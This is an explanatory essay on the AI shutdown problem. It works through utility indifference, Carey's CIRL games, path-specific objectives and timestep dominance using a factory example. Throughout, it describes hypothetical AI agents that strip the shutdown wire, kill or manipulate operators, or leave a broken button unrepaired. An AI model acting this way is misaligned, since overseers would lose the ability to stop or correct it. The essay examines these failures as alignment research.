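# Making an AI preserve its shutdown button and the people who can press it

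## The shutdown button and the chain of causes behind it

A shutdown button is any means of stopping an AI system, such as a switch on a wall, a command typed at a terminal, or a message to the computers that run it. The shutdown problem is how to design an AI that obeys the button, does not interfere with it, and is otherwise good at its work. Researchers have mostly treated this as a problem of motive. An AI with almost any goal can achieve more of it by staying on, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Most proposed designs try to remove that reason.

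An AI with no motive to resist shutdown may still cut the button's wiring, or kill the people who would have pressed it, because they are in the way of something else it is doing, so removing that motive doesn't prevent the damage. It would help to give the AI a reason to keep the button working and the people able to press it, but many designs don't.

These problems don't arise for weak systems. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. MuZero doesn't know that anyone could shut it down and couldn't prevent it anyway, so whether it stops depends only on what people want. If an agent knows about its off-switch and can act on the wider world, whether it stops also depends on the agent.

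### The links of the chain

In Thornley's set-up, pressing the button transmits a signal that causes the agent to shut down. People control shutdown if the button always works, the button stays within their control, and the agent always responds. The second condition covers a lot. This section uses "shutdown chain" to mean the whole sequence from someone judging that the AI should stop to the AI stopping.

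The chain starts with people who are alive and know enough to see that something is wrong. An AI can keep them from seeing it by lying to them, or just by doing its work in a form that nobody can follow. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) call a human "vigilant" if they request shutdown whenever the available information suggests that letting the AI continue is worse than stopping it.

Next, the people must be willing to press the button. Thornley mentions promises and threats as ways an AI could influence them. Carey and Everitt add a subtler case, in which an AI makes itself indispensable. If switching it off would do serious harm, a sensible operator won't press the button, even if nobody has been deceived. The people must also be able to reach the button, which a locked door or a lost password can prevent.

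Next, the hardware can fail, either the button itself or whatever carries its signal. Finally, the AI has to respond. Carey and Everitt distinguish the AI's decision to obey from everything actually stopping. An AI that has already started other programs with no off-switch of their own may obey fully while those programs continue its work. Conversely, a robot can stop because someone pulls its plug, whatever it decided.

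An AI can attack most of these links on purpose. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), the paper that posed the shutdown problem in its usual form, lists disabling the shutdown code, physically blocking the button, manipulating the programmers and building new agents without buttons. But every link can also fail by incidental damage, meaning harm that the AI doesn't seek but accepts because its task goes slightly better that way. For example, an AI laying a pipe might cut the cable that carries the shutdown signal because the shortest route for the trench runs through it. Some links can also fail without the AI's involvement, as when a battery in the button runs flat. An AI that only avoids doing damage doesn't help in that case, because somebody has to notice the fault and repair it.

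### Expected utility and the three-step model

Much of the theory treats the AI as an agent that maximises expected utility. A utility function assigns every outcome a number, called its utility. For each action, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, then adds up the products. The sum is the action's expected utility, and the agent takes the action with the highest one. An even chance of 10 or 0 has an expected utility of 5, so the agent prefers it to a certain 4.

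Real AI systems don't have a utility function that programmers can read and edit. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the assumption that they do to a textbook exercise about a perfect sphere on a frictionless slope. Someone who can't solve the idealised case will have more trouble with the real one.

The model that Soares and colleagues use has three steps:

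1. The agent takes a first action, $a_1$.
2. The programmers press the button or don't, and the agent receives one observation, $o$. Some of the possible observations, the set *Press*, indicate that someone has pressed the button.
3. The agent takes a second action, $a_2$.

The agent plans backwards. For each first action and each observation it works out which second action would score best, written $A_2(a_1, o)$. It then picks the first action that maximises

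$$\sum_{o} p(o\,;a_1)\cdot U(a_1, o, A_2(a_1,o))$$

where $p(o\,;a_1)$ is the probability of seeing $o$ after doing $a_1$.

The utility function $U$ has two parts. The task utility, $U_N$, is the programmers' first attempt at writing down what they want. It may be wrong, which is why they want a button. The shutdown utility, $U_S$, rewards stopping. In its simplest version, it assigns a high constant to any second action that counts as shutting down and a low constant to any other. The obvious combination sets $U$ equal to $U_N$ when the observation lies outside *Press* and to $U_S$ when it lies inside. Soares and colleagues then ask what corrections this combination needs.

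In this model, the programmers are part of $p(o\,;a_1)$, along with the button and the wire. If the first action kills the programmers or cuts the wire, the probability of *Press* drops to zero. If the action goes so well that nobody wants to stop the AI, the probability also falls, and nothing in $p$ distinguishes this case from the other two.

*Press* is also a set of observations the agent receives. If the agent has cut the button's wire, then in the model the button has not been pressed, even if people are physically pressing it. The agent keeps maximising $U_N$, which is the correct choice under its own utility function.

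### Upstream, downstream and the do-operator

To see what the model squeezes into one probability, it helps to draw the causes out separately:

```
first action --> people --> press --> signal --> stop
      |                                 ^
      +-----------> wiring -------------+
```

An arrow runs from a cause to its effect. A variable is upstream of everything it helps cause, directly or through other variables, and downstream of everything that helps cause it. The state of the people is upstream of the button press, while the signal and the stop are downstream of it. The wiring is neither upstream nor downstream of the press. It doesn't influence whether anyone presses the button, but it determines whether pressing it has any effect.

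The do-operator represents outside interference in causal models of this kind. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) defines it on a model in which a function fixes the value of each variable from the values of its direct causes. Evaluating do(X = x) means replacing the function for X with the constant x and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In the diagram, this removes the arrows into X but keeps the arrows out of it.

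Setting X = x by intervention, written do(X = x), differs from learning that X = x. Suppose the AI's first action has a one in five chance of killing the operators, living operators press the button half the time, and dead ones never do. The probability of a press is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Anyone who learns that an operator pressed the button can be certain that an operator was alive. Under do(press = yes), the chance that the operators are alive is still 0.8, because a press imposed from outside is not evidence about its usual causes. The press still has its normal effects, so the signal arrives if the wiring holds.

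Carey and Everitt use the operator to define obedience. An AI is obedient if it would certainly shut down if an intervention set the human's request to "shut down". In symbols, this is $P(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 1$, where $H$ is the request and $S$ is the shutdown event. An AI can satisfy this even if nobody is left to make a request, so Carey and Everitt require vigilance as a separate condition.

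### Four informal properties and five formal desiderata

Soares and colleagues state their goal twice. Early in the paper, they say in ordinary language what it takes for an AI to be corrigible, that is, to tolerate or assist correction by the people responsible for it. Later, after introducing the three-step model, they set conditions on the utility function $U$. The table matches the two accounts loosely, since the pairing isn't in the paper.

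| Informal: a corrigible AI should | Formal: the utility function $U$ must |
|---|---|
| tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off | (1) give an incentive to shut down once someone presses the button; (2) give no incentive to prevent a press |
| not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers | (2) again; (3) give no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause a press |
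| tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least notify the programmers | no counterpart |
| preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, including when it builds new subsystems or modifies itself | (4) give an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands |
| (nothing) | (5) otherwise have the agent maximise $U_N$ |

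The formal version omits repair entirely and limits the fourth informal property to new agents that the AI builds. The full informal property also covers the programmers by implication, since they can't shut anything down if they are dead.

The AI digging the trench meets every condition on the formal list, even though it cuts the cable. No signal reaches it, so (1) doesn't apply. It cuts the cable to shorten the trench and gets no reward for preventing a press, so it doesn't violate (2). It isn't trying to get the button pressed and it builds no successor, so it doesn't violate (3) or (4). Under (5), it must do whatever scores best on $U_N$, which is to dig. The same argument applies if the operators are in the trench's path instead of the cable.

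Soares and colleagues offered the five formal desiderata as a minimum ("at least the following") and said that they weren't yet sure what corrigible behaviour entails. But later writers have often worked from only those five, or fewer. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) paraphrases the five, which don't cover repair, as the definition of corrigibility. Its own design includes a separate term for keeping the switch usable, but that term penalises any change in the predicted chance that shutdown works, including an increase from mending a broken switch.

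Thornley notes in a footnote that corrigibility in the original sense includes repairing the button, and that his own notion, shutdownability, differs. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists all four informal properties but then excludes repair and preservation from the discussion. Narrowing the scope is a reasonable way to keep a paper manageable, but when paper after paper does it, repair and preservation remain as unsolved as they were in 2015.

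Some writers kept the requirement that the AI preserve its button. The page *Utility indifference* on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, states a problem closely related to the shutdown problem. Its first condition is that the AI wants to preserve the button and the behaviour that the button triggers. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* likewise describes a search for an AI that doesn't destroy the button and that installs the same one on any robots it builds. Neither statement of the problem mentions keeping alive the people who can press the button.

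### Three attitudes to the chain

An AI may have a motive to break the chain of causes that leads to its shutdown. Suppose the AI values continuing to run at 10 and shutting down at 2, and expects the button to be pressed with probability one half. Leaving the button alone is then worth 6. If disabling the button loses it 1, disabling is worth 9, so it disables the button. It would do the same for any loss below 4. If the reward for shutdown is raised above 10, the AI instead gains by getting itself switched off, if need be by alarming people into pressing the button. Soares and colleagues prove general versions of both results.

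People disagree about how much of this to expect from real systems. Thorstad points out that an AI may have several goals at once, and that some of them, such as respect for human preferences, could count against self-preservation. Getting from "survival helps with most goals" to "the AI will resist when the stakes are catastrophic" therefore requires assumptions about what those goals are and how much weight each has, and Thorstad finds that nobody has adequately supplied them.

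An AI may instead have no concern for the chain, and many designs aim for this. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* proposes that the agent should use resources to get from a worse outcome to a better one among the cases where the button stays unpressed, but should use none to make a press more or less likely. Such an agent won't fight its operators by putting a padlock on the button, but it also won't put up a guard rail to save their lives, because that would make a press more likely. Carey and Everitt observe that agents designed with utility indifference, one family of such designs, don't necessarily have an incentive to preserve equipment used only during shutdown or to make sure that they receive the correct instruction.

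An AI may instead have a preservation incentive, meaning that its own goals make it willing to give up some task utility to keep the shutdown chain working. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) claims something of this kind for its agent, an "emergent incentive" to protect the reward function that encodes the shutdown behaviour, with extra layers in case something neutralises that incentive. This covers the AI's end of the chain, but the human end is harder to cover. One later proposal, which treats the button press as an event without causes, explicitly makes no attempt to have the agent "actively maintain the function of the shutdown button or the human operators". The proposal adds that the AI doesn't particularly care if one of its actions happens to kill the operators as a side effect.

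A preservation incentive also has to be the right size. Soares and colleagues reject the idea that an agent should preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs", because such an agent could devote valuable resources to repeatedly verifying that it can still shut down. But if the incentive is worth only one unit of utility, the agent will prefer any plan that gains two by cutting the cable.

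## Why an agent that is indifferent to shutdown still damages the button

### A factory with three plans

An AI runs a factory. Its task utility, $U_N$, counts units of output, and each morning it picks one of three plans.

- Plan A leaves everything intact and yields 100 units.
- Plan B strips the wire between the shutdown button and the AI, puts the copper to use and yields 100.1 units.
- Plan C vents exhaust through the control room, because that route is a little shorter. The exhaust kills the operators, and the plan yields 100.1 units.

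Under plan A, the operators press the button with probability 0.1, and a press that works leaves an output of 0 units. Under plan B, no signal arrives however often they press. Under plan C, nobody is left to press. These figures are invented, and the gain from doing damage is deliberately set at only a thousandth of the day's output. The AI knows exactly what each plan does, including what happens to the wire and what exhaust does to people, so more knowledge wouldn't change its choice.

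An AI that maximises expected output scores A at 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90, and scores B and C at 100.1. Ten of the 10.1 extra units come from escaping the risk of shutdown, which gives the AI a motive to break the shutdown chain. The remaining 0.1 comes from the copper or the shorter vent, and the AI would gain it even if the operators never meant to press the button.

A better task utility would count the operators' lives, which alone would make the AI avoid plan C. But $U_N$ may be wrong, and the factory example tests what a design does when $U_N$ leaves out the operators and the wire.

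Thorstad objects that simple models of shutdown ignore what an AI learns from being asked to stop. A request is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an AI that cares about avoiding harm may then prefer to stop. This doesn't help in the factory, because the AI picks its plan before anyone asks it to stop, and if it picks plan B or C, no request reaches it.

### A payment for being stopped

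Utility indifference is meant to remove the ten units. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) starts with a person in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The AI can still defect if it first takes control of the explosives, the detonators or the person. Armstrong proposes removing its reason to do so by making it indifferent to being destroyed.

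The obvious way to do this is to give the AI a fixed amount of utility, $c$, for shutting down when someone presses the button. Plan A then scores 90 + 0.1$c$, which beats 100.1 only if $c$ is above 101. But running normally under plan A is worth 100, so any $c$ large enough to protect the wire also gives the AI a reason to press its own button.

A fixed payment also goes out of date. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery. It now expects more from carrying on than the payment is worth, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown. Their version of indifference therefore lets the payment depend on what the agent has done:

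$$U(a_1,o,a_2)=\begin{cases}U_N(a_1,o,a_2) & \text{if } o\notin \textit{Press}\\ U_S(a_1,o,a_2)+f(a_1) & \text{if } o\in \textit{Press}\end{cases}$$

The correction term $f$ is the difference between two expectations:

$$f(a_1)=E[U_N \mid O\notin \textit{Press}\,;a_1]-E[U_S\mid O\in \textit{Press}\,;a_1]$$

The positive part is a bonus equal to the utility the agent would have expected from its task if nobody had pressed the button, which removes any reason to prevent a press. The negative part subtracts the utility the agent expects from $U_S$ once somebody presses the button, which is meant to remove any reason to cause a press.

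$f$ can be computed without circularity, even though its expectations depend on the agent's second action, which depends on $U$, which contains $f$. Because $f$ depends only on the first action, it is a constant by the time the agent chooses $a_2$, and adding a constant to every option doesn't change which one is best. After a press, the agent therefore picks the $a_2$ that maximises $U_S$, so it shuts down as intended, and $f$ can be computed from that choice.

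To find what the agent maximises when it chooses $a_1$, take the two cases separately. If nobody presses, $U$ equals $U_N$, so its expected value is $E[U_N\mid O\notin \textit{Press}\,;a_1]$. If somebody presses, the expected value is

$$E[U_S\mid O\in \textit{Press}\,;a_1]+f(a_1)=E[U_N\mid O\notin \textit{Press}\,;a_1]$$

because the $U_S$ terms cancel. Both cases have the same value, so their average has that value too, whatever the probability of a press:

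$$E[U\,;a_1]=E[U_N\mid O\notin \textit{Press}\,;a_1]$$

The right-hand side is the action's expected task utility given that nobody presses the button. Soares and colleagues write it $v_N(a_1)$.

In the factory, let $U_S$ be 0 for a clean shutdown. Plan A has $v_N$ = 100, so $f$ = 100 − 0 = 100, and its expected utility is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (0 + 100) = 100. Plans B and C have $v_N$ = 100.1.

| Plan | Units if nobody presses | Chance that a press gets through | Score, plain maximiser | Score, indifferent agent |
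|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: leave everything intact | 100 | 0.1 | 90 | 100 |
| B: strip the wire | 100.1 | 0 | 100.1 | 100.1 |
| C: kill the operators | 100.1 | 0 | 100.1 | 100.1 |

For $f$ to be defined, a press must have some chance of happening under every plan, because $f$ contains an expectation conditional on a press. Carey and Everitt state this condition explicitly when they restate the result. It doesn't affect the choice here, because plans B and C would both still score 100.1 if one signal in a million got through.

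The correction has removed the ten units as intended, so the agent wouldn't give up even a hundredth of a unit to make a press less likely. But it gets 100.1 units instead of 100 if it strips the wire or gasses the operators, so it does one or the other and has no preference between them.

### Any gain, at any cost to shutdown

Soares and colleagues prove this generally in their Theorem 4. For any two first actions $a_1^*$ and $a_1^\#$, the agent prefers $a_1^*$ if $v_N(a_1^*) > v_N(a_1^\#)$. The proof is the derivation above, which shows that $E[U\,;a_1]$ equals $v_N(a_1)$ for every action, so ranking actions by $U$ is the same as ranking them by $v_N$.

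The theorem counts in the design's favour at first. Deceiving the programmers or barricading the button usually costs some task utility, and the agent won't pay it. However, the ranking also ignores everything that happens if somebody does press. To make this precise, the paper defines a second quantity,

$$v_S(a_1)=E[U_S\mid O\in \textit{Press}\,;a_1]$$

which measures how well a shutdown would go after the agent has done $a_1$. An action that leaves the agent unable to shut down fully has a low $v_S$. Theorem 6 compares two actions for which

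$$\varepsilon = v_N(a_1^*)-v_N(a_1^\#)>0 \quad\text{and}\quad \delta = v_S(a_1^\#)-v_S(a_1^*)>0$$

So $a_1^*$ is better for the task by $\varepsilon$ and worse for shutdown by $\delta$. The agent prefers $a_1^*$, however small $\varepsilon$ is and however large $\delta$ is. This follows from Theorem 4, since $v_S$ doesn't appear in the agent's ranking.

The paper's example is an agent starting a construction project, for which it has to write software to control the heavy machinery. It could write software that brings the machines safely to a halt when someone presses the button, but that takes a little extra time. Suppose the careful version has $v_N$ = 100 and $v_S$ = 0, and the quick version has $v_N$ = 100.1 and $v_S$ = −1,000,000, because the machines would carry on without anyone in control. The corrections are:

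- careful version: $f$ = 100 − 0 = 100
- quick version: $f$ = 100.1 − (−1,000,000) = 1,000,100.1

If somebody presses the button, the agent gets 0 + 100 = 100 with the careful software and −1,000,000 + 1,000,100.1 = 100.1 with the quick software. The runaway machinery subtracts a million, but the correction adds it back, so the agent writes the quick version.

Making $U_S$ harsher doesn't help, because $f$ grows to match. For the agent to expect the same value with and without a press after every possible first action, $f$ has to cancel every difference in how well shutdown would go. $U_S$ still determines what the agent tries to do after a press, but it can't influence anything the agent does beforehand, which is when most damage to the shutdown chain happens.

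Soares and colleagues trace the problem to a tension between two of their desiderata, one about new agents and the other about maximising $U_N$ otherwise. A $U_N$ maximiser takes an extra 0.1 regardless of the effect on shutdown, so an agent that acts exactly like one until someone presses the button must take it too. A cleverer correction with the same property would have the same problem. According to the paper, Armstrong's version of indifference avoids this failure, but the agent then acts as if it had false beliefs and takes bad gambles.

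The theorems don't show how often a damaging plan will be the best one for the task, but simple reasoning about maximisation gives part of the answer. The best of all the plans open to the AI is at least as good for the task as the best plan that leaves the shutdown chain intact. The two are equally good only if the AI can keep the chain intact without doing any worse at the task. A weak system with few options may well lose nothing by keeping it intact. An AI that can reroute exhaust, reuse materials and write its own control software has many more chances of finding a plan that gains 0.1 by damaging something.

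### Acting as if nobody will ever press the button

Equivalently, until it sees whether someone has pressed the button, the indifferent agent behaves exactly like a $U_N$ maximiser that is certain nobody will. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this behaviour "effective disbelief" and list it among the purposes of indifference methods. They compare two agents betting on a coin. One is convinced that it can only land tails. The other knows it may land heads, but gets a fixed reward whenever that happens, so its bets make no difference in that case. Both will bet on tails at any odds.

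Armstrong and O'Rourke see two advantages in indifference methods: programmers can apply them to a reward function too complex for anyone to understand in full, and the indifference should last even if the agent becomes far more capable than the programmers. A method can have both advantages without requiring the agent to look after anything, including its shutdown button.

An agent that disregards the possibility of a press gains nothing from keeping the button working. Suppose the battery in the factory's button runs flat. Plan A scores 99.99 if the agent replaces the battery and 100 if it doesn't, so the agent leaves the flat battery in place. It won't tell the operators either if doing so would also lower its score by 0.01.

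Conditioning on "nobody pressed" can also lead the agent to arrange its own shutdown. In the paper's example, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, its expected utility is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected task utility given no press is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm. It is "managing the news", since it acts as if arranging a press after a bad result could prevent that result.

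In the coin example, this only produces a pointless gadget. But operators also press the button in response to news, so the same arithmetic applies to them. Suppose the factory's daily output is 120 or 80 with equal probability, and the operators press the button exactly when it is 120, because high output comes with smoke that they object to. Leaving the operators alone scores 80, the output given no press. Getting rid of them scores 100, the average of the two outputs. The agent would give up almost 20 units to get rid of them, so it has a motive to attack the chain, even though the design was meant to give it none. Soares and colleagues point out that if an agent expects people to shut it down after what it regards as very good news, it has an incentive to modify those people.

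If the operators press only when output is 80, the effect reverses. Leaving them alone scores 120, and the agent would give up almost 20 units to keep them alive. This gives the agent an incentive to preserve operators, which the design otherwise lacks, but only those who stop the factory when $U_N$ is low. They are hardly needed, because the AI is already trying to raise $U_N$. The button matters most when $U_N$ is high and the result is bad anyway, and the agent would give up units to remove the operators who press it then.

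Soares and colleagues thought that some form of counterfactual reasoning might fix this problem. Causal versions of indifference apply that idea by setting the button press with the do-operator instead of conditioning on it. Soares and colleagues were less hopeful about the failure in Theorem 6, because it comes from the compensation that makes the agent indifferent.

### A hundredth of a unit either way

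*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how little it can take for an indifferent agent to damage its shutdown button. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an AI serves a person's preferences while learning them from what the person does. The paper uses small games as part of a wider critique of value learning, but two of them, 3c and 3d, test a simple form of utility indifference.

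In each game, the AI can take a safe option, worth 1 to the human, or a risky one, worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. With probability 0.9, the AI has the right reward function. With probability 0.1, the programmers have made a sign error and the AI values the risky option at 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. Both values are above 1, so a faulty AI chooses the risky option whatever the human tells it to do.

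The usual route to the risky option passes through a "button state", where the human can order a shutdown that the programmers have hard-coded the AI to obey. But the AI can also bypass the button state and go straight to the risky option, leaving the human no chance to stop it. To remove the incentive to do this, the programmers reward the AI for shutting down. The reward equals what the AI would expect to get from carrying on once it has reached the button state, so a faulty AI gets 2 + 52θ for stopping.

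In game 3c, avoiding the button state lowers the AI's utility by a trivial amount, which the published version, Carey (2018), sets at 0.01. The human first orders the safe option, then orders a shutdown if the AI enters the button state anyway. A faulty AI expects the same utility from the button state whether or not the shutdown order comes, so it has no reason to give up 0.01 to avoid that state. It enters, and the human shuts it down. The human's strategy yields 1 with a sound AI and 0 with a faulty one, for an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

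The only change in Game 3d is that going round gains the AI 0.01, because it can use the button's physical or computational resources for something else. A faulty AI always goes round. In 5 per cent of games the AI is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50, which lowers the human's average by 2.5. Even if every other game earned the human the maximum of 2, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6, so no strategy gives the human a positive expected result.

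The two games differ by only 0.02 in what the AI gets for going round, while the faulty AI may value the risky option at 54. A small difference matters in the factory example too. If copper were cheaper and plan B yielded 99.9 units, an indifferent agent would leave the wire alone, but a plain maximiser would still strip it because 99.9 is more than 90. Indifference protects the wire if cutting it would involve some loss for the AI. Carey argues that there is no reason to count on such a loss, and that a slight benefit from dismantling the button is just as realistic.

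Carey also considers a stricter kind of indifference, in which the utility the AI gets for shutting down matches what it would get by avoiding shutdown altogether. The extra 0.01 then no longer decides the AI's choice. But if the AI stays exactly indifferent, its options are tied, and maximising expected utility doesn't determine which one it takes. In Carey's words, the action it selects "will often be undefined". If plans A, B and C all scored 100.1, an AI that broke ties at random would still do damage two times in three.

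One could break ties by having the AI defer to the human. Carey rejects this because the AI would face a tie whenever it could shut down or change the probability of a shutdown. It would constantly ask for orders, which defeats the purpose of giving it autonomy.

A narrower rule would have the AI choose, among tied plans, one that leaves the shutdown chain intact. This avoids Carey's objection, since the AI doesn't have to ask anyone. But under the correction that Soares and colleagues use, B is ahead of A by 0.1, so the plans aren't tied and the rule never applies. Under the stricter kind of indifference, the rule would apply constantly, because almost anything a capable AI does has some effect on whether people will want to stop it. The rule, rather than the AI's task, would then determine most of its decisions.

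Carey concludes by asking for a small shutdown module that could override the rest of the system, with code that engineers could verify. The AI should have no incentive to remove or damage the module, and should have "some small incentive" to keep it around. In the factory, that incentive has to exceed 0.1 units.

### Having no incentive is different from being safe

An agent that is indifferent to shutdown may damage the button's wire as a side effect, whereas people had feared deliberate tampering. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the world "manipulable" if deliberate action on it can easily cause harm. It calls that part "stable" if an agent that isn't trying to influence it is unlikely to have bad side effects on it. Something can be both, like a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays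 shut when handled at random.

They compare this to a precaution in computing. If a program makes its user type out a folder's full name before deleting it, accidental deletion becomes unlikely, but a malicious user can still type the name. The precaution makes the system safe but not secure. Removing an AI's incentive to influence something does the opposite, because it protects against an AI that would attack on purpose but doesn't reduce accidents or side effects.

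Farquhar and colleagues propose path-specific objectives as a general way to remove an agent's incentive to control some part of the world. The designers mark off a "delicate" part, $Z$, such as a person's political beliefs. An ordinary agent scores an action $a$ by $U(a, Z_a)$, the utility that results when $Z$ responds to $a$. Under a path-specific objective, the agent instead uses $U(a, Z_{\bar a})$, which treats $Z$ as if it had developed the way it would have under some default action $\bar a$. The agent therefore gets no reward for anything it achieves by changing $Z$, and Farquhar and colleagues prove that it has no incentive to control $Z$. They add that it may still systematically affect $Z$ as a side effect.

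In the factory example, let $Z$ be whether a press gets through, and let plan A be the default. The AI now scores every plan as if a press would get through with probability 0.1. Plan A scores 90, while B and C score 0.9 × 100.1 = 90.09. The AI gains nothing by escaping shutdown, but it still does the damage because B and C score 0.09 higher than A.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent must push them into the river to get past. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long path for 1.

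This works because the agent stood to gain from the person's absence. Suppose instead that the long way had a shortcut worth 1.1, along a narrow bank where the agent couldn't pass without knocking someone into the water. The gain comes from the shorter route and would be the same if nobody were standing there. The path-specific objective scores the shortcut at 1.1 and the ordinary route at 1, so the agent takes the shortcut. Plan C has the same structure.

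The paper also reports a simulation in which removing the incentive wasn't enough. In the simulation, a group of recommendation systems picks articles for ten types of user, and users become more interested in whatever they see. Every ten steps, copies of the best-performing systems replace the worst. Without intervention, this process favours systems that make users' tastes more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated the users' preferences as delicate and tried three ways of estimating how those preferences would have developed by default. All three slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy.

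None of them stopped the drift. Preferences drifted to some extent even when the systems chose articles completely at random, because in this simulation seeing an article is enough to change a user's tastes. An accurate system causes more drift than a random one, even with no incentive to change its users, because it keeps showing them the same topics. The simulation is small and assumes that users' tastes are unstable, so it isn't evidence about real users. But it shows that removing an incentive can reduce an effect without bringing it near zero.

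Carey and Everitt prove a result about when utility indifference is enough, and it depends on the same distinction. An indifferent agent will keep the human vigilant and obey the shutdown requests that it receives, provided that:

1. whichever first action is best for the task, given no request, leaves the human vigilant;
2. that action also leaves the agent able to obey;
3. every instruction remains possible, whatever the agent does;
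4. shutting the agent down never does harm.

Conditions 1 and 2 amount to assuming that the shutdown chain is stable. Both fail in the factory, where B and C are the best plans for the task when there is no shutdown request. After B, the AI can't obey because no signal reaches it. After C, the operators are dead, so no one is left to be vigilant, and condition 3 also fails because no one can request shutdown. The theorem is sound, but it doesn't protect against the AI that strips the wire, because it assumes that such a plan is never the best one.

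In another example, the AI leaves the operator alive but not vigilant. The AI can gain γ, which can be any positive number, by manipulating the operator, who may then fail to request a shutdown they would have wanted. An indifferent agent manipulates the operator to collect γ, then obeys whatever instruction it gets. Despite this obedience, the human's expected utility is −1/4, which is worse than if they had shut the AI down at the start. Causal indifference gives the same result.

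Proving that something is stable is difficult because it means ruling out every way an agent might disturb it while doing something else. A single harmful side effect is enough to show that it isn't stable. Farquhar and colleagues regard stability as "contingent, empirical, and a matter of degree". They suggest that it may be a reasonable assumption for systems that engineers can isolate, and for things that already withstand competing pressures, as political preferences may.

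They also point out that the assumption is especially doubtful when the state of the delicate thing is correlated with success at the task. In their example, the articles a user finds most interesting are also the most radicalising, so a recommender that looks only for interesting articles will radicalise that user every time. Copper wire is similar for an AI that can use copper. The AI is searching for useful things, including the wire, so it is more likely to disturb the wire than if it acted at random, when it might miss the wire for years.

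Engineers can run the wire through a steel conduit, so that stripping it takes more effort than the copper is worth. An indifferent agent will then leave it alone. The operators are harder to protect this way because they have to breathe the air in the building.

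## Later designs that remove the motive to resist shutdown

Utility indifference compensates the AI for exactly what it loses when someone shuts it down. Two later designs need no such compensation. In one, the AI has no preference between a short run and a long one. In the other, it chooses its actions as if it could refuse shutdown, but accepts shutdown anyway. Both designs remove reasons to attack the shutdown button or the people who can press it, but neither gives the AI a reason to protect them.

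### No preference about when to stop

An ordinary maximiser has a reason to resist shutdown if it values continuing more than stopping, and a reason to seek shutdown if it values stopping more. It has neither reason only when the two values are exactly equal, which is rare.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) instead proposes agents with incomplete preferences. A trajectory is, roughly, a possible life of the agent, ending at shutdown. The agent has preferences between trajectories of the same length, such as preferring more output to less, but lacks a preference between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley uses "lacks a preference" to mean only that the agent chooses at random between the two options. Raising a full day's output from 100 units to a million wouldn't make the agent prefer the full day to an early stop.

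In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) train agents with a reward that penalises repeated choices of the same trajectory length. The agent can't remember which lengths it chose before, so it does best by choosing at random. In some of the tests, an agent collects coins on a small grid and can press a button that delays shutdown. Neutrality is highest when the agent is equally likely to choose every length, and Usefulness compares the coins it collects with the most it could collect in a run of that length. Trained agents came close to the maximum on both. Neither measure covers whether the means of shutdown still work.

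Thorstad objects to the loss of performance. In one example, an agent can extend its run from two steps to five and so collect both coins on the board. A fully neutral agent extends the run only half the time, even if the longer run offers a thousand coins.

### Timestep dominance

In practice a plan rarely fixes the moment of shutdown. It gives each possible moment some probability, so Thornley needs a rule for comparing such plans. One plan *timestep-dominates* another if two conditions hold:

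1. for every possible time of shutdown, its expected total utility given shutdown at that time is at least as high as the other plan's;
2. for at least one of those times, it is higher.

The agent must prefer the dominating plan.

Suppose an agent can leave its button alone and earn 1 at the first step, or block the button and earn 0. Either way, it earns 2 more at the second step if it is still running. The chance of shutdown after the first step is 0.9 if it leaves the button alone and 0.1 if it blocks the button. An ordinary maximiser scores leaving at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 and blocking at 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so it blocks. But leaving dominates blocking, because it earns 1 rather than 0 if shutdown comes early and 3 rather than 2 if it comes late.

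In the comments under *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley conjectures that this holds for all resistance. Resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could otherwise use for its task. So some plan without resistance will do at least as well for every shutdown time, and better for some.

The factory's plans B and C break this pattern because they bring a gain. The rule also doesn't apply to this choice. The definition of dominance compares two plans only if they give some probability to the same shutdown times, because an expectation given an impossible event is undefined. Plan A allows an early stop, but B and C rule it out, so none of the three dominates another.

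The agent then needs a further principle to settle the choice. Thornley has suggested, as one candidate, maximising expected total utility among the plans that no other plan dominates. Under this rule A scores 90 and B scores 100.1, so the agent strips the wire. It would do so even if B yielded only 91 units, which brings back the ten-unit motive to escape shutdown.

Thornley avoids this by requiring the agent to give every logically possible event some probability, however small. If one signal in a million still gets through under plans B and C, then all three plans yield 0 units given an early stop. Given a full day, A yields 100 and the others yield 100.1. B therefore dominates A, and the agent is now required to prefer stripping the wire. The same holds for killing the operators. If B yielded only 91 given a full day, A would dominate it and the agent would have to prefer leaving the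 wire intact.

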